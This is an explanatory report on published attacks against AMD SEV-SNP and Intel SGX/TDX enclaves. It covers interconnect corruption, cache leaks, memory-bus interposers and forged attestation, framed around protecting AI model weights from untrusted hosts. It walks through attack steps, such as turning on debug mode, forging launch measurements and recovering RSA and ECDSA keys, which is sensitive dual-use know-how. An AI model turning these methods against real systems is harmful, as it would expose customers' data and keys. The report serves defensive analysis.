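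A modern server processor consists of several smaller chips in one package. AMD joins them with the Infinity Fabric, an interconnect with two parts. The data part carries reads and writes between the cores, memory and devices. The control part is a separate network that carries settings for nearly every component in the package.

Routing rules in the interconnect determine whether an address leads to memory or to a device. The BIOS has to set some of these rules because motherboards have different layouts. This was reasonable when a server's owner trusted the BIOS. SEV-SNP treats both the BIOS and the hypervisor as possible attackers, but AMD left them able to change many of the interconnect's settings.

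The Secure Processor's reads and writes travel over this interconnect, and its firmware relied on them reaching their intended destinations. A group at ETH Zurich found four ways to exploit this reliance and treats them as a family in *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*.

#### Fabricked: writes that never arrive

When a server starts, the Secure Processor sets the routes to memory, and the BIOS cannot change them. The BIOS then sets the routes to devices and should request that the Secure Processor lock those too. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) found that the Secure Processor did not check whether the BIOS had done so. A BIOS that skipped the request could still start the server, and SEV-SNP would appear to be working.

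Unlocked device routes mattered even though the Reverse Map Table is in memory, because the interconnect checked the device routes first for requests from the Secure Processor, including requests for memory. Memory requests from the main cores followed the memory routes.

The host could therefore mark the table's addresses as belonging to a device. No device existed there, so the interconnect discarded the Secure Processor's writes without reporting an error. Setup appeared to succeed, but the memory still held whatever the hypervisor had put there, which could include entries that let the hypervisor keep editing the table.

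With the table under their control, the researchers could overwrite a guest context page. To turn on debugging, they changed the encrypted block that contains the debug setting. They could not choose what the new block would decrypt to, but a changed AES block decrypts to effectively random bits, so each attempt had a 50% chance of turning the setting on:

expected number of attempts = 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2

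Over 1,006 runs, the attack averaged 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The Secure Processor would then decrypt any of the CVM's memory on request. A key broker that refuses CVMs in debug mode would not detect this, because the host can enable debug mode after the broker has checked the report.

The researchers also forged attestation. They started an approved image, copied its encrypted measurement, and pasted it over the measurement of a malicious image. In every attempt, the Secure Processor then used its genuine key to sign a report stating that the malicious CVM was running the approved software.

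The team tested the attack on one Zen 5 server chip, the EPYC 9135, on a motherboard that accepts a custom BIOS. It did not test a cloud server. Many motherboards run only a BIOS signed by their maker, which would stop some attackers. But SEV-SNP does not depend on that check, and cloud companies often use motherboards of their own design.

#### BreakFAST: a privileged helper

BreakFAST leaves the Reverse Map Table intact but stops the IOMMU from checking it. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) calls this a confused deputy attack, in which a program with few privileges tricks a more privileged one into acting for it.

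AMD's interconnect has privilege levels from 0 to 7, with 0 the highest. The Secure Processor works at level 0 and software on the main cores at level 7. The hypervisor could read the control registers of several components inside the processor, but the hardware ignored its writes to the important ones. The hypervisor could still choose the addresses at which those registers appeared.

The researchers created their own CVM with debugging allowed, so they could ask the Secure Processor to copy data into the CVM's memory. They then remapped a component's registers to the same addresses as that memory. The Secure Processor checked that the destination belonged to the CVM and made the copy. The interconnect again routed the write to the device instead of the memory, so the Secure Processor wrote the data into the component's registers, using the highest privilege level.

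One of these components, called FASTREG, gives access to the control network. The network has 4 gigabytes of addresses, which FASTREG exposes through a one-megabyte window with 4,096 possible positions. AMD has not documented FASTREG, so the researchers worked out its purpose by experiment. They used it to switch off the IOMMU's checks, which took 133 milliseconds and had to be done only once per boot.

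After that, a graphics card under the hypervisor's control could read and write protected memory. BreakFAST used an ordinary GeForce RTX 3080 to turn on debugging and to forge attestation, as in Fabricked. Turning on debugging worked in all 100,000 attempts on a test CVM and took 3.2 milliseconds on average. The attack works on Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips and does not need a modified BIOS.

#### Staleus: two versions of the same memory

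Staleus uses the caches where the main cores keep recently written data, without redirecting anything. Until a core copies that data back to memory, the memory holds an older version. A request from the Secure Processor normally checks the caches for newer data first.

The Secure Processor connects to the interconnect through a bridge, hardware that translates between two communication standards. A setting in the bridge controls whether its requests check the caches. In *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found that the hypervisor could change this setting at any time. The Secure Processor and the main cores could then read different data from the same address.

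Suppose the hypervisor writes to an empty page and leaves the data in a cache. It then hands the page to the Secure Processor to use as a guest context page. The Secure Processor writes the guest context straight to memory, which leaves the hypervisor's data in the cache. When the cache later writes that data back to memory, it overwrites the guest context. The page now contains data the hypervisor chose, but the Reverse Map Table still lists it as a valid context page.

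Schlüter and Shinde used this to give a running CVM a second context page with debugging turned on, after the customer's attestation check had succeeded using the original page. They also showed how to make a guest's own writes disappear. In one test, the Linux kernel wrote random numbers to a program's memory, and the attack then restored the page's old contents. A program that made a cryptographic key from the old contents could end up with a predictable key.

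The attack worked on Zen 4 and Zen 5. On Zen 3, which has a different version of the interconnect, changing what seemed to be the same setting had no effect.

#### Mior: a graphics card in place of memory

Mior, which became public in November 2026, attacks the same step as Fabricked, when the Secure Processor fills in the Reverse Map Table. In Fabricked, the interconnect discarded the Secure Processor's writes. *Mior* (2026) describes redirecting both reads and writes to the memory of a graphics card that the attacker controls, so the Secure Processor reads back the same values it wrote.

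The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that the researchers used a card because they believe the Secure Processor reads the values back to check them. The check passed even though part of the real table stayed unset, including the entry that protects the table itself. The researchers then turned on debugging in all 1,000 attempts and forged attestation in a separate test.

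The researchers call Mior a software-only attack, although it needs control of the hypervisor and BIOS and a device such as a graphics card, which a server for AI models will usually already contain. Ciphertext Hiding did not stop either test, and the debug commands give the attacker decrypted memory anyway.

The team ran Mior on one Zen 5 chip. It thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be affected but had no suitable motherboard to test them on.

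### Why repairing one flaw did not remove the others

The group reported Fabricked in August 2025 and both BreakFAST and Staleus that September, months before AMD published its advisory on Fabricked in April 2026. All three flaws existed at the same time, in different parts of the interconnect, so the four attacks were not a series of ways around AMD's patches.

Schlüter and colleagues proposed that the Secure Processor make sure the device routes are locked before it fills in the table. It would also have to recheck the routes after locking them, since locking a malicious route would make it permanent. This would stop Fabricked, but BreakFAST and Staleus use other settings, namely the positions of components' registers and the bridge's treatment of caches.

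A broader fix would make the interconnect send the Secure Processor's memory requests to memory regardless of the device routes. Fabricked and BreakFAST both depend on device routes diverting these requests away from memory. The researchers could not tell whether AMD can correct this with new firmware or needs to change the hardware. The fix would not stop Staleus, in which the requests do reach memory.

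Mior came after AMD's patch for Fabricked. Its discoverers say it is a separate flaw, unrelated to the patch, and also works on older firmware. They again used a BIOS that left the routing settings unlocked, so the patch evidently did not make every kind of unlocked route harmless.

More such flaws may exist. Schlüter and Shinde found four other settings that the hypervisor can change and that affect where the Secure Processor's requests go. Changing them only made the Secure Processor stop responding, but the researchers think someone who knew the hardware better might be able to use them in an attack.

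A complete search from outside is impractical. On a Zen 5 chip, the researchers counted about 8.6 million control registers that returned meaningful values. Trying a wrong one can crash the whole server, which takes about five minutes to restart. Each of the control network's 4,096 ranges has room for 262,144 registers, so if every attempt caused a crash, testing a single range would take:

262,144 × 5 minutes = 1,310,720 minutes, or about 2.5 years

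Testing each of a register's 32 bits separately would take 80 years. AMD knows what its registers do, so it could review them much faster. Schlüter and Shinde want AMD to apply a general rule that less privileged components must not control how data flows to and from more privileged ones.

It is hard to say whether Intel's chips have similar problems. According to *Staleus*, the attack's website, the flaw does not affect Intel TDX, which does not rely on this kind of coprocessor for its security. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to study how Intel's interconnect guards against a malicious BIOS but gave up because Intel has not documented the mechanism. AMD has published much of the relevant code, which helped the researchers find these flaws. The lack of comparable attacks on Intel is therefore only weak evidence that its design is safer.

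### StackWarp: one wrong signature

StackWarp uses a setting in the main cores rather than in the interconnect. A program keeps temporary data, such as where to return after finishing a task, in an area of memory called the stack. A register called the stack pointer holds the current position in the stack. To save time, AMD's cores have a circuit called the stack engine that tracks changes to the pointer.

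In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) showed that a malicious host can use the stack engine to shift the stack pointer inside a CVM. This makes the CVM read or write the wrong data without the host decrypting its memory. The attack depends on simultaneous multithreading (SMT), AMD's version of hyperthreading.

According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD* (2026), an attacker can use StackWarp to get past password checks, run code in the CVM's kernel, and recover a 2,048-bit RSA private key from a single faulty signature.

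An error of this kind can reveal an RSA key because of a shortcut that signing software often takes. The key depends on two secret prime numbers, p and q, whose product n is public. The software calculates the signature separately for p and q, then combines the results. If only one calculation goes wrong, the faulty signature is still correct for the other prime, and anyone can find that prime with a little arithmetic.

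Take p = 5 and q = 11, so n = 55, and let the public exponent be 3. The correct signature on the message 8 is 2, because 2³ = 8. Suppose an error in the calculation for 11 produces the signature 47 instead:

47³ = 103,823, which leaves a remainder of 38 when divided by 55

38 − 8 = 30

The largest number that divides both 30 and 55 is 5, one of the secret primes. Dividing 55 by 5 gives the other, 11. The same method works on a 2,048-bit key, because finding a common divisor is fast even when factoring n directly is infeasible.

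An attack on integrity can therefore expose secrets. A thief who obtained a CVM's private RSA key could impersonate the CVM, or decrypt a model's data key if the key broker had encrypted it with the matching public key.

StackWarp follows *CacheWarp* (2024), an attack that could undo a CVM's recent writes to memory. Schlüter and Shinde trace both to processor settings that AMD had let the hypervisor change, which is also the root problem in the interconnect attacks. AMD released microcode updates for StackWarp in July and October 2025. A customer can also disallow SMT in a CVM's launch policy, and the attestation report shows that choice.

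### SKYFALL: data left in a cache

SKYFALL reads data that a CVM has left in the first-level cache, as Foreshadow did on Intel chips. The cache can store the data for an address in any of several slots. To avoid checking them all, AMD's processors predict the slot from a short hash of the address and check the full address a moment later. Two addresses can have the same hash, so a program may get data from the wrong slot and leave measurable traces of it before the processor detects the mismatch.

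AMD had disclosed Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of flaws based on this guess, in July 2025. Before *SKYFALL*, researchers had exploited hashes of virtual addresses, the ones that programs use. *SKYFALL* reports that the processor also hashes physical addresses, including some that it uses only internally. An attacker can pick a virtual address whose hash matches that of a physical address and so reach data that no program should be able to read.

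The attack also needs the secret to be in the cache. When a CVM starts running, the processor loads the register values it saved when the CVM last stopped. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Google, found that the hypervisor could make the CVM's start fail. When it failed, the processor had already put part of the saved data in the cache, and it skipped the usual cleanup.

They recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test CVM. The key extraction was somewhat artificial, because they had changed the CVM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead interrupt the CVM after each instruction until the key appeared. This endangers AI models because a CVM that decrypts weights also handles the key in its registers.

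SKYFALL exploits gaps in the defences AMD had already added against Transient Scheduler Attacks, which makes it the clearest example here of an incomplete patch. It does not let the attacker change memory or forge reports.

### The Milan attestation seed

In May 2026, researchers also extracted the root attestation seed, the secret behind SEV-SNP's attestation reports, from EPYC Milan chips. They used the chain of firmware flaws mentioned in the first section. Milan is the Zen 3 generation of EPYC server chips and the first to support SEV-SNP.

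An attacker with the seed, like one with a stolen SGX attestation key, can sign reports on any computer. The forgeries in Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior require the attacker to keep control of the vulnerable server, because its genuine Secure Processor signs the false measurement.

Patching also helps less after such a theft. New firmware gives the chip a new attestation key, but a thief with the root seed should be able to calculate that key too, because an update cannot replace a secret fused into the chip. Customers can refuse reports from a chip they know to be compromised, or stop accepting all Milan chips.

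### What AMD has repaired

In the table, "secrecy" means that the attacker can read a CVM's data, "integrity" that they can change it, and "attestation" that they can produce a false report.

| Attack and CVE | What the attacker controls | What is lost | Chips | AMD's response and patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked (CVE-2025-54510) | Hypervisor and BIOS | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | Shown on Zen 5; patches cover Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Acknowledged; advisory and patches in April 2026 |
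| BreakFAST (CVE-2025-61971, CVE-2025-61972) | Hypervisor and a device that can access memory | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | Zen 4 and 5 | Accepted as in scope; advisory issued |
| Staleus (CVE-2025-54509) | Hypervisor | Secrecy, integrity | Zen 4 and 5 | Acknowledged; the repair requires new firmware |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | Shown on Zen 5; Zen 3 and 4 possibly affected | Secure Processor firmware dated August 2026; wider firmware for server makers planned for December |
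| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with SMT on | Integrity, and through it secrecy | Zen processors | Microcode in July and October 2025; embedded chips scheduled for April 2026 |
| SKYFALL (CVE-2026-40671) | Hypervisor | Secrecy | EPYC server chips | Microcode dated August 2026; wider firmware for server makers planned for November |
| Milan seed extraction | The chip's firmware, through a chain of flaws | Attestation | Zen 3 (EPYC Milan) | An update cannot change the fused secret |

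The details of the Fabricked patches come from Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. In November 2026, AMD was telling customers to get the BIOS updates for Mior and SKYFALL from the makers of their servers. Going through the server makers adds the kind of delay that left SGX machines unpatched after ÆPIC Leak.

The cloud companies that patch the servers may also be the attackers. Schlüter and colleagues point out that these companies have to learn of a flaw before their customers do, because only they can update the servers. Giersfeld and colleagues reported BreakFAST on 26 September 2025 and agreed to keep it secret until 12 May 2026, 228 days later. A cloud company that heard about the flaw from AMD during that time could have used it against customers who did not know about it.

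### What AMD does not promise to stop

AMD treated all six named attacks in the table as flaws to repair, because a malicious host should not be able to carry them out under SEV-SNP's threat model. It takes a different view of several other possible attacks by the same host.

AMD's threat model excludes ordinary cache attacks. AMD acknowledges that well-known ones work against every version of SEV, as *CacheWarp* notes, and leaves the defence to programmers. These attacks reveal patterns of memory access, which can disclose a good deal about an AI workload, as a later section shows. SKYFALL also uses a cache, but it reads the data itself, which no programmer could prevent. AMD also excludes attacks that use devices fitted to the memory bus.

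The flaw can also be in the software inside the CVM. In 2024, ETH Zurich researchers used a malicious hypervisor to send a CVM unexpected interrupts, signals that make a processor stop and run other code. They got past authentication and gained full administrative access on both AMD and Intel systems. According to SecurityWeek, AMD said the flaw was in Linux's support for SEV-SNP, and the researchers said Intel had reached the same conclusion. Linux developers produced patches, so customers had to update their own CVMs instead of waiting for new processor firmware.

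### Choosing which machines get the key

A developer who releases a model's key to AMD servers can require recent firmware. The forged reports contained a false measurement but the server's real firmware version, so a broker that insists on patched versions should reject a server that is vulnerable to a known attack. This check does not stop someone who has stolen a Milan seed, because the thief can write any version into the report.

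Splitting the key would not stop a bank that used Fabricked on its own server if the holders relied only on the report, because each holder would see a valid report for a malicious loader. With Staleus or SKYFALL, the bank could run the approved loader without forging anything, wait for the holders to release the key, and then read it.

Splitting a key is more useful when enclaves from different manufacturers hold the shares. Signal's SVR3 works this way, and none of these AMD flaws would have exposed the shares on Intel's and Amazon's hardware.

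## Cheap devices on the memory bus: from Battering RAM to DDRop

AMD could issue new firmware to fix most of the flaws that malicious hosts exploited. Neither AMD nor Intel has a similar fix for interposers, small circuit boards that fit between a memory module and its slot. These devices exploit weaknesses in the memory encryption itself. Since 2025, researchers have published four such attacks on server enclaves. Each requires someone to install the device and the attacker to control the host's software. A cloud company could do both, as could a bank that runs a developer's model in its own building.

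| Attack | What the device does | Cost | Memory | Systems attacked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Redirects memory accesses | Under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Reading and changing the memory of SGX enclaves |
| WireTap (2025) | Records traffic | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | A machine's attestation key |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | The key that certifies attestation keys (Intel); a program's signing key (AMD) |
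| DDRop (September 2026) | Drops writes | $159 in parts | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Reading a protected machine's memory and forging a measurement (TDX) |

Current servers use DDR5, the newer generation of memory. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says WireTap and Battering RAM were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors, while the TEE.fail attack works on the fourth and fifth generations and on Xeon 6.

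The prices matter because people who play down these attacks often argue that expensive laboratory equipment is needed to carry them out. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues trace the usual figure of around $170,000 to earlier research and call it vastly overestimated. They built their own set-up from second-hand equipment. DDRop's $159 excludes the cost of designing and assembling the device, but the team has published its designs, so a later attacker could skip most of that work.

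### Recovering a key from repeated ciphertexts

WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks, in which the device only records what crosses the memory bus. Intel and AMD both encrypt memory deterministically, so an attacker can match repeated ciphertexts to known values.

The attacker needs control of the host to make the useful data appear on the bus. Data in a processor's cache doesn't cross the bus, so the host has to keep flushing it to memory. Intel requires at least eight memory modules to enable TDX or SGX, which gives 16 channels of DDR5, and TEE.fail's device recorded only one. Chuang and colleagues worked out which addresses used that channel and changed the operating system's kernel to put the data they wanted there. They also paused the enclave at chosen moments to synchronize its work with their recordings.

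Their target was Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave, which holds a key that certifies a machine's attestation keys. Both SGX and TDX depend on it. Whoever has this key can certify their own attestation keys and use them to sign reports on any computer.

The enclave signs with ECDSA, which generates a new secret number k for each signature. The software reads k a few bits at a time and looks up the matching table entry for each group of bits. The table's contents are public, but the order of the lookups reveals k. The researchers built a dictionary of the entries' ciphertexts and compared it with the ciphertexts that crossed the bus. If the software read four bits at a time, the table would have 16 entries, and 64 matches would reveal a 256-bit k.

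Anyone who knows k for one signature can calculate the private key d. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s × k = z + r × d (mod n)

where z comes from the signed message and n is a public prime. Take n = 97, z = 5, r = 10 and s = 57, and suppose the device reveals that k is 7. Then s × k is 399, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 97, so r × d must leave a remainder of 11 − 5 = 6. The only d below 97 that fits is 20, since 10 × 20 = 200 also leaves 6. With real numbers, the calculation is just as direct. TEE.fail needed to watch only one signing operation.

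The attacked machine was fully updated, and Intel's attestation service rated it as trusted. WireTap had earlier extracted an SGX attestation key from an older machine within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek.

Chuang and colleagues recovered a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a CVM on an AMD Zen 5 server. The code's running time did not depend on the key, and the server had Ciphertext Hiding turned on. Neither protection stopped the attack, because the device reads the ciphertext from the memory bus.

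A passive device is much less suited to reading a model's weights directly. Each 16-byte block holds eight two-byte weights, which have far too many possible combinations for a dictionary, and the weights do not change while the model runs. A thief would do better to steal an attestation key and use it to obtain the model's key from the developer's key broker.

### What WireTap and TEE.fail obtained from deployed networks

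Blockchain networks were convenient targets because many let anyone with a valid attestation report join. The WireTap team used its stolen key to forge reports for Secret Network and Phala, which both run private smart contracts. SecurityWeek reports that the forged reports gave the researchers contract encryption keys, with which they could decrypt stored contract data across each network. The attack also undermined Crust, a blockchain storage system.

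Researchers had already obtained Secret Network's master key in 2022 through a processor flaw that Intel later patched. WireTap did not need such a flaw. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues then obtained the current master key by a different method. They used their device to extract the private key that a node's enclave uses to receive the master key, and decrypted the master key themselves. They did not need a forged report, so better protection for Intel's attestation enclaves would not have stopped them.

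They also attacked BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars in value each month. A malicious operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of users' orders undetected.

### Passing NVIDIA's attestation without an enclave

For AI developers, the most serious result of TEE.fail is that a stolen Intel key also defeats the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running ordinary software in TDX virtual machines:

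1. They extracted the certification key from one genuine Intel server.
2. On a computer without enclave protection, they forged a TDX report stating that approved software was running in a CVM.
3. They presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a GPU in another computer as if it were their own.
4. The customer's checks succeeded, while the work ran with no enclave protection at all.

They did this with two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model. They did not have to break the GPU or steal any of NVIDIA's keys. An NVIDIA report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but the customer relies on software in the CVM to show that their own work is using that GPU. Once an attacker can forge the CVM's report, they can attach a report from a GPU located anywhere.

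In the bank example, the attacker would put their own public key in the forged report. The developer's broker would check the CPU and GPU evidence, find nothing wrong, and encrypt the model's data key with the attacker's public key, so the attacker could decrypt it. Holders of a split key who checked only that evidence would make the same mistake. The attacker could do this with a single Intel server of their own, without access to the bank's servers, unless the broker accepts only known machines.

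### Battering RAM: two addresses for one place

An active device changes how the memory behaves. Battering RAM creates an alias, a second address that leads to the same physical memory. Its predecessor, BadRAM, created aliases in 2024 by making a memory module misreport its size. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes that check for aliases.

Intel's checks had a gap that its engineers had described in 2021. As Johnson and colleagues explain, the marks on enclave memory expose an alias when ordinary software uses it. But if the alias leads from one enclave's memory to another's, both memory lines have the same mark, so only the firmware's check at startup can find it.

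Battering RAM's device behaves normally during startup and redirects memory accesses later. An attacker who runs an enclave on the same machine can then copy the victim's ciphertext. Server SGX encrypts all enclaves with one key, so the attacker can wait until the victim's address belongs to their own enclave, restore the ciphertext there and read it as plain data. They can also do the reverse to change the victim's data. Intel accepts that the attack gives arbitrary access to SGX memory and can expose attestation keys.

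KU Leuven, where several of the researchers work, says the device costs less than €50. The redirection trick is impractical on DDR5, which sends commands to memory in a different format.

### DDRop: writes that disappear

DDRop avoids this obstacle by dropping writes instead of redirecting them. The device makes the memory module reject a write and hides the error from the processor. The old ciphertext stays in place and still decrypts correctly, because it was valid when the processor wrote it. The processor therefore cannot detect that the value is out of date.

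Others had anticipated this kind of attack. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for protecting the connection between processors and memory, described how an attacker could leave stale data in memory by manipulating the command and address signals. In 2025, the security company Fortanix told Intel about a potential attack using a device that could replay old memory contents. DDRop is the first active attack to work on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

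#### A stale page table

On TDX, Intel's trusted module manages each virtual machine's page tables, which translate its addresses into physical ones. The module encrypts them with the virtual machine's own key, so the hypervisor cannot edit them. DDRop corrupts a table as the module creates it:

1. The attacker launches their own protected virtual machine and arranges for a page of memory to hold ciphertext that will decrypt to page-table entries of the attacker's choice.
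2. The hypervisor gives that page to the TDX module to use as a new page table.
3. The module tries to clear the page by writing empty entries, but the device drops those writes.
4. The module continues as if the table were empty. It still holds the attacker's entries, and the processor follows them.

The attacker's virtual machine can now map its memory to any physical address on the server, including pages that belong to other customers or to the TDX module. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time.

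#### Turning on debug mode

In TDX's default mode, the attacker can use this access to overwrite a victim's control data, which includes the setting that allows debugging. The victim's data is encrypted with a different key, so whatever the attacker writes decrypts to effectively random bits. As in Fabricked, each attempt has a 50% chance of turning the setting on. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 97%.

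The hypervisor can then request the victim's memory in plaintext. Afterwards the attacker restores the original ciphertext, and the victim keeps running with its attestation status unchanged. A developer could lose a model's weights this way even after doing every check correctly before releasing the key.

#### Forging a launch measurement

The other attack on TDX targets a virtual machine that the attacker owns and has loaded with malicious software. The attacker maps the machine's memory onto its control data, where the TDX module recorded the measurement at launch. This time the same key encrypts both, so the attacker can write exactly what they want to the control data. They replace the measurement with that of an approved program, and Intel's hardware then signs a report containing the false value.

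As with the forgeries on AMD chips, the attacker has to keep using the machine that signs the report. A broker that accepts only known servers would stop most people with a stolen key, but not the owner of a known server who had fitted DDRop to it.

#### Which attacks survive Intel's stronger mode

In TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode, the authentication code for each line of memory depends on the ciphertext, the address and the key, according to Intel's technical paper. If the attacker's virtual machine overwrites a victim's data, the code does not match the victim's key, and the processor does not use the data. The attacks that read a victim's memory and turned on the victim's debug mode therefore worked only in TDX's default mode.

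An attacker can still forge a measurement in Intel's stronger mode. A dropped write leaves both the old ciphertext and its old authentication code in place, and the two still match. The attacker then changes only data encrypted under their own key, so those codes match too. For a developer who releases a model's key based on an attestation report, this result matters most, because a malicious loader with an approved measurement will receive the key. The stronger mode would protect a model that was loaded honestly and is already running on a shared server from the debug attack, but it would not stop the bank from starting a malicious loader.

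The results on AMD are more limited. De Meulemeester and colleagues showed that DDRop can interfere with SEV-SNP virtual machines, but the debug and measurement attacks they report are on TDX.

### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD do not dispute that the devices work. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan to mitigate TEE.fail, because physical attacks were outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Intel took the same position on all three attacks from 2025 and declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, for Battering RAM or WireTap.

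The companies can point to warnings in their own documents. For example, a 2021 paper by Johnson and colleagues described the limits of server SGX's memory encryption.

Intel was less consistent about TDX. Its original white paper listed aliasing among the physical attacks TDX would help defend against, but its later technical paper says the default mode offers no protection against physical changes to memory. A customer who read only the white paper could reasonably have expected more protection than the default mode provides.

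De Meulemeester and colleagues object mainly to how companies sell and use enclaves. They argue that companies promise confidential computing will protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can reach the machines. DDRop requires only brief physical access. The researchers say a technician or contractor could install the device, someone could add it during shipping, or a government could compel the company to grant access. Once the device is in place, the attacker can do the rest in software.

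Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, relays an account that puts the visit needed for TEE.fail at three minutes. DDRop's device also takes minutes to install, but unlike TEE.fail's, it doesn't need to slow down the memory, so staff would have one fewer sign that something was wrong.

Chuang and colleagues focus on customers, many of whom use server enclaves to avoid trusting an operator, even though the enclaves rely on the data centre's operator for physical security. The problem is most obvious on open blockchains, where anyone could be the operator. It also applies to a developer who installs a model on a client's premises.

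Leaving physical attacks out of the threat model is easiest to justify when the host is a large cloud company with a reputation to protect. But reputation does little to prevent compelled access, since a company under a court order may have no choice and may not be allowed to tell its customers. The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research, although a passive device leaves little evidence.

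AMD described bus attacks as very complex in 2020, but researchers have since shown that they can be carried out with equipment that students and hobbyists can afford. Chip makers can still decline to defend against these attacks, but they can no longer justify that decision by saying that few people could carry them out.

### Repairing the encryption

Servers already in use will remain exposed to these devices. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not update the memory encryption engine through microcode, so any hardware fix will require new chips.

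#### Randomising what the bus carries

The software remedies for repeating ciphertexts, such as storing a counter next to the secret, also work against passive devices. They must be applied to every 16-byte block that holds a secret. Reserving half of each block for a counter would double the memory used by sensitive data, which is acceptable for a few keys. TEE.fail recommends such measures but warns that they are likely to have high overhead.

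Chip makers could instead have the hardware vary the encryption at every write. The processor would need a record of what it used each time to decrypt the data later. An eight-byte counter for each 64-byte line, for example, would take up an eighth as much space as the data, or 128 gigabytes for a terabyte of memory. Varying the encryption would defeat WireTap and TEE.fail, but it would not defeat DDRop if the device could drop the new data and the new counter together, leaving an old pair that still matched.

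#### Adding integrity codes

Intel recommends its cryptographic integrity mode against alias attacks such as Battering RAM. But Intel lists the mode for fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, and the attack was on third-generation Xeons, so the advice is of limited use to their owners. The mode also doesn't protect against passive devices, because the memory encryption is still deterministic.

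#### Checking that memory is current

Stopping DDRop requires freshness, and the established way to provide it is the integrity tree that Intel removed from its server chips. *SecDDR* gives the protected memory of early SGX as 96 megabytes. Since each additional level multiplies coverage by eight, five more levels would give:

96 megabytes × 8⁵ ≈ 3 terabytes

Four levels would cover only 384 gigabytes, so a server with a terabyte of memory needs all five, which adds the extra memory accesses that led Intel to drop the tree.

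A tree that covers less memory might be practical. Apple's Secure Enclave, for example, protects a small portion of memory from replay, according to *SecDDR*. A server chip could protect only page tables, control data and attestation enclaves. That would block the two TDX attacks described above, though an attacker could still drop writes to a customer's own data.

The processor and the memory module could also authenticate everything they send each other. Both would count messages, so after a dropped write their counts would no longer match. This needs no tree, because the counters are kept for the connection rather than for each line of memory. Intel already does something similar on the link between two processors in one server, which Johnson and colleagues say is protected against eavesdropping, tampering and replay.

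Memory modules would need new circuits to do the same. *SecDDR* objects that earlier designs of this kind require the customer to trust the entire module. Someone who swapped in a modified module during shipping would be inside the protected connection. Its own design aims to protect the connection at a lower cost, but server makers would still have to agree on a new kind of memory module.

#### Putting memory in the processor's package

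An interposer needs a memory slot, and memory in the same package as the processor, as on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, has none. The drawback is that the manufacturer has to fix the capacity in advance and fit it all in the package, so a server's owner could no longer add modules to reach a terabyte.

AI servers may tolerate this better than other servers, because most of the weights end up in GPU memory. The CVM could decrypt the weights in small portions and pass each one to the GPU, keeping only its software, the keys and the current portion in the package. Current servers do not work this way, and the CVM's staging buffers and ordinary working memory would have to shrink considerably.

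### Guarding the machine and proving where it is

Until new hardware arrives, the practical defence is to keep attackers away from the memory slots, for example with the guarded rooms and two-person rule in the SL5 draft. Guards do not help if the device is already inside a server when it is delivered, so the owner also has to inspect incoming machines and memory modules.

A remote customer then needs assurance that their work is running in the guarded building. The simplest method is a list of approved processors, which Chuang and colleagues say several blockchain projects are adopting. The list fails if anyone ever gets physical access to an approved machine and steals its key, because reports signed with that key will appear to come from inside the building.

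*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the cloud company vouch for a machine's location. The design uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records which software a machine has started and signs the record. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its data centres, so the customer gets one signed statement that depends on Intel and another that depends on the cloud company.

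The design compares the measurements that TDX and the TPM each made as the virtual machine started, and ties both to the same physical server. Without these checks, an attacker could combine a TDX report from a server at home with a TPM record from a rented cloud machine. Rezabek and colleagues built the design on Google Cloud servers that customers rent whole, using Intel TDX. It does not yet work on AMD SEV-SNP, which has no registers for recording software loaded after launch.

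Proof of location requires the customer to also trust the cloud company. Rezabek and colleagues consider this reasonable because the company would lose more than it could gain by attacking its own servers. Proof of location does little for a customer who bought an enclave to avoid trusting the cloud company, but it would stop an outsider who buys a server, extracts its key and poses as part of a well-known cloud.

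If the server is in the bank's building, proof of location would only confirm that the party the developer is worried about has the machine. The bank and the developer could instead put the server in a data centre run by a company that neither controls, which is the role Rezabek and colleagues intend for the cloud provider. If that company also held a share of the model's key, it could inspect the memory slots before each launch and withhold its share if it found a device. The bank would have to give up its demand to run the model on its own premises.

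## What an AI workload reveals without decryption

A server's owner can learn a lot about a CVM without attaching a device to its memory or decrypting anything. The host manages the CVM's memory and shares the processor's caches with it, so the host can observe which parts of memory the CVM uses and when. If a program chooses memory addresses based on a secret, these observations reveal the secret.

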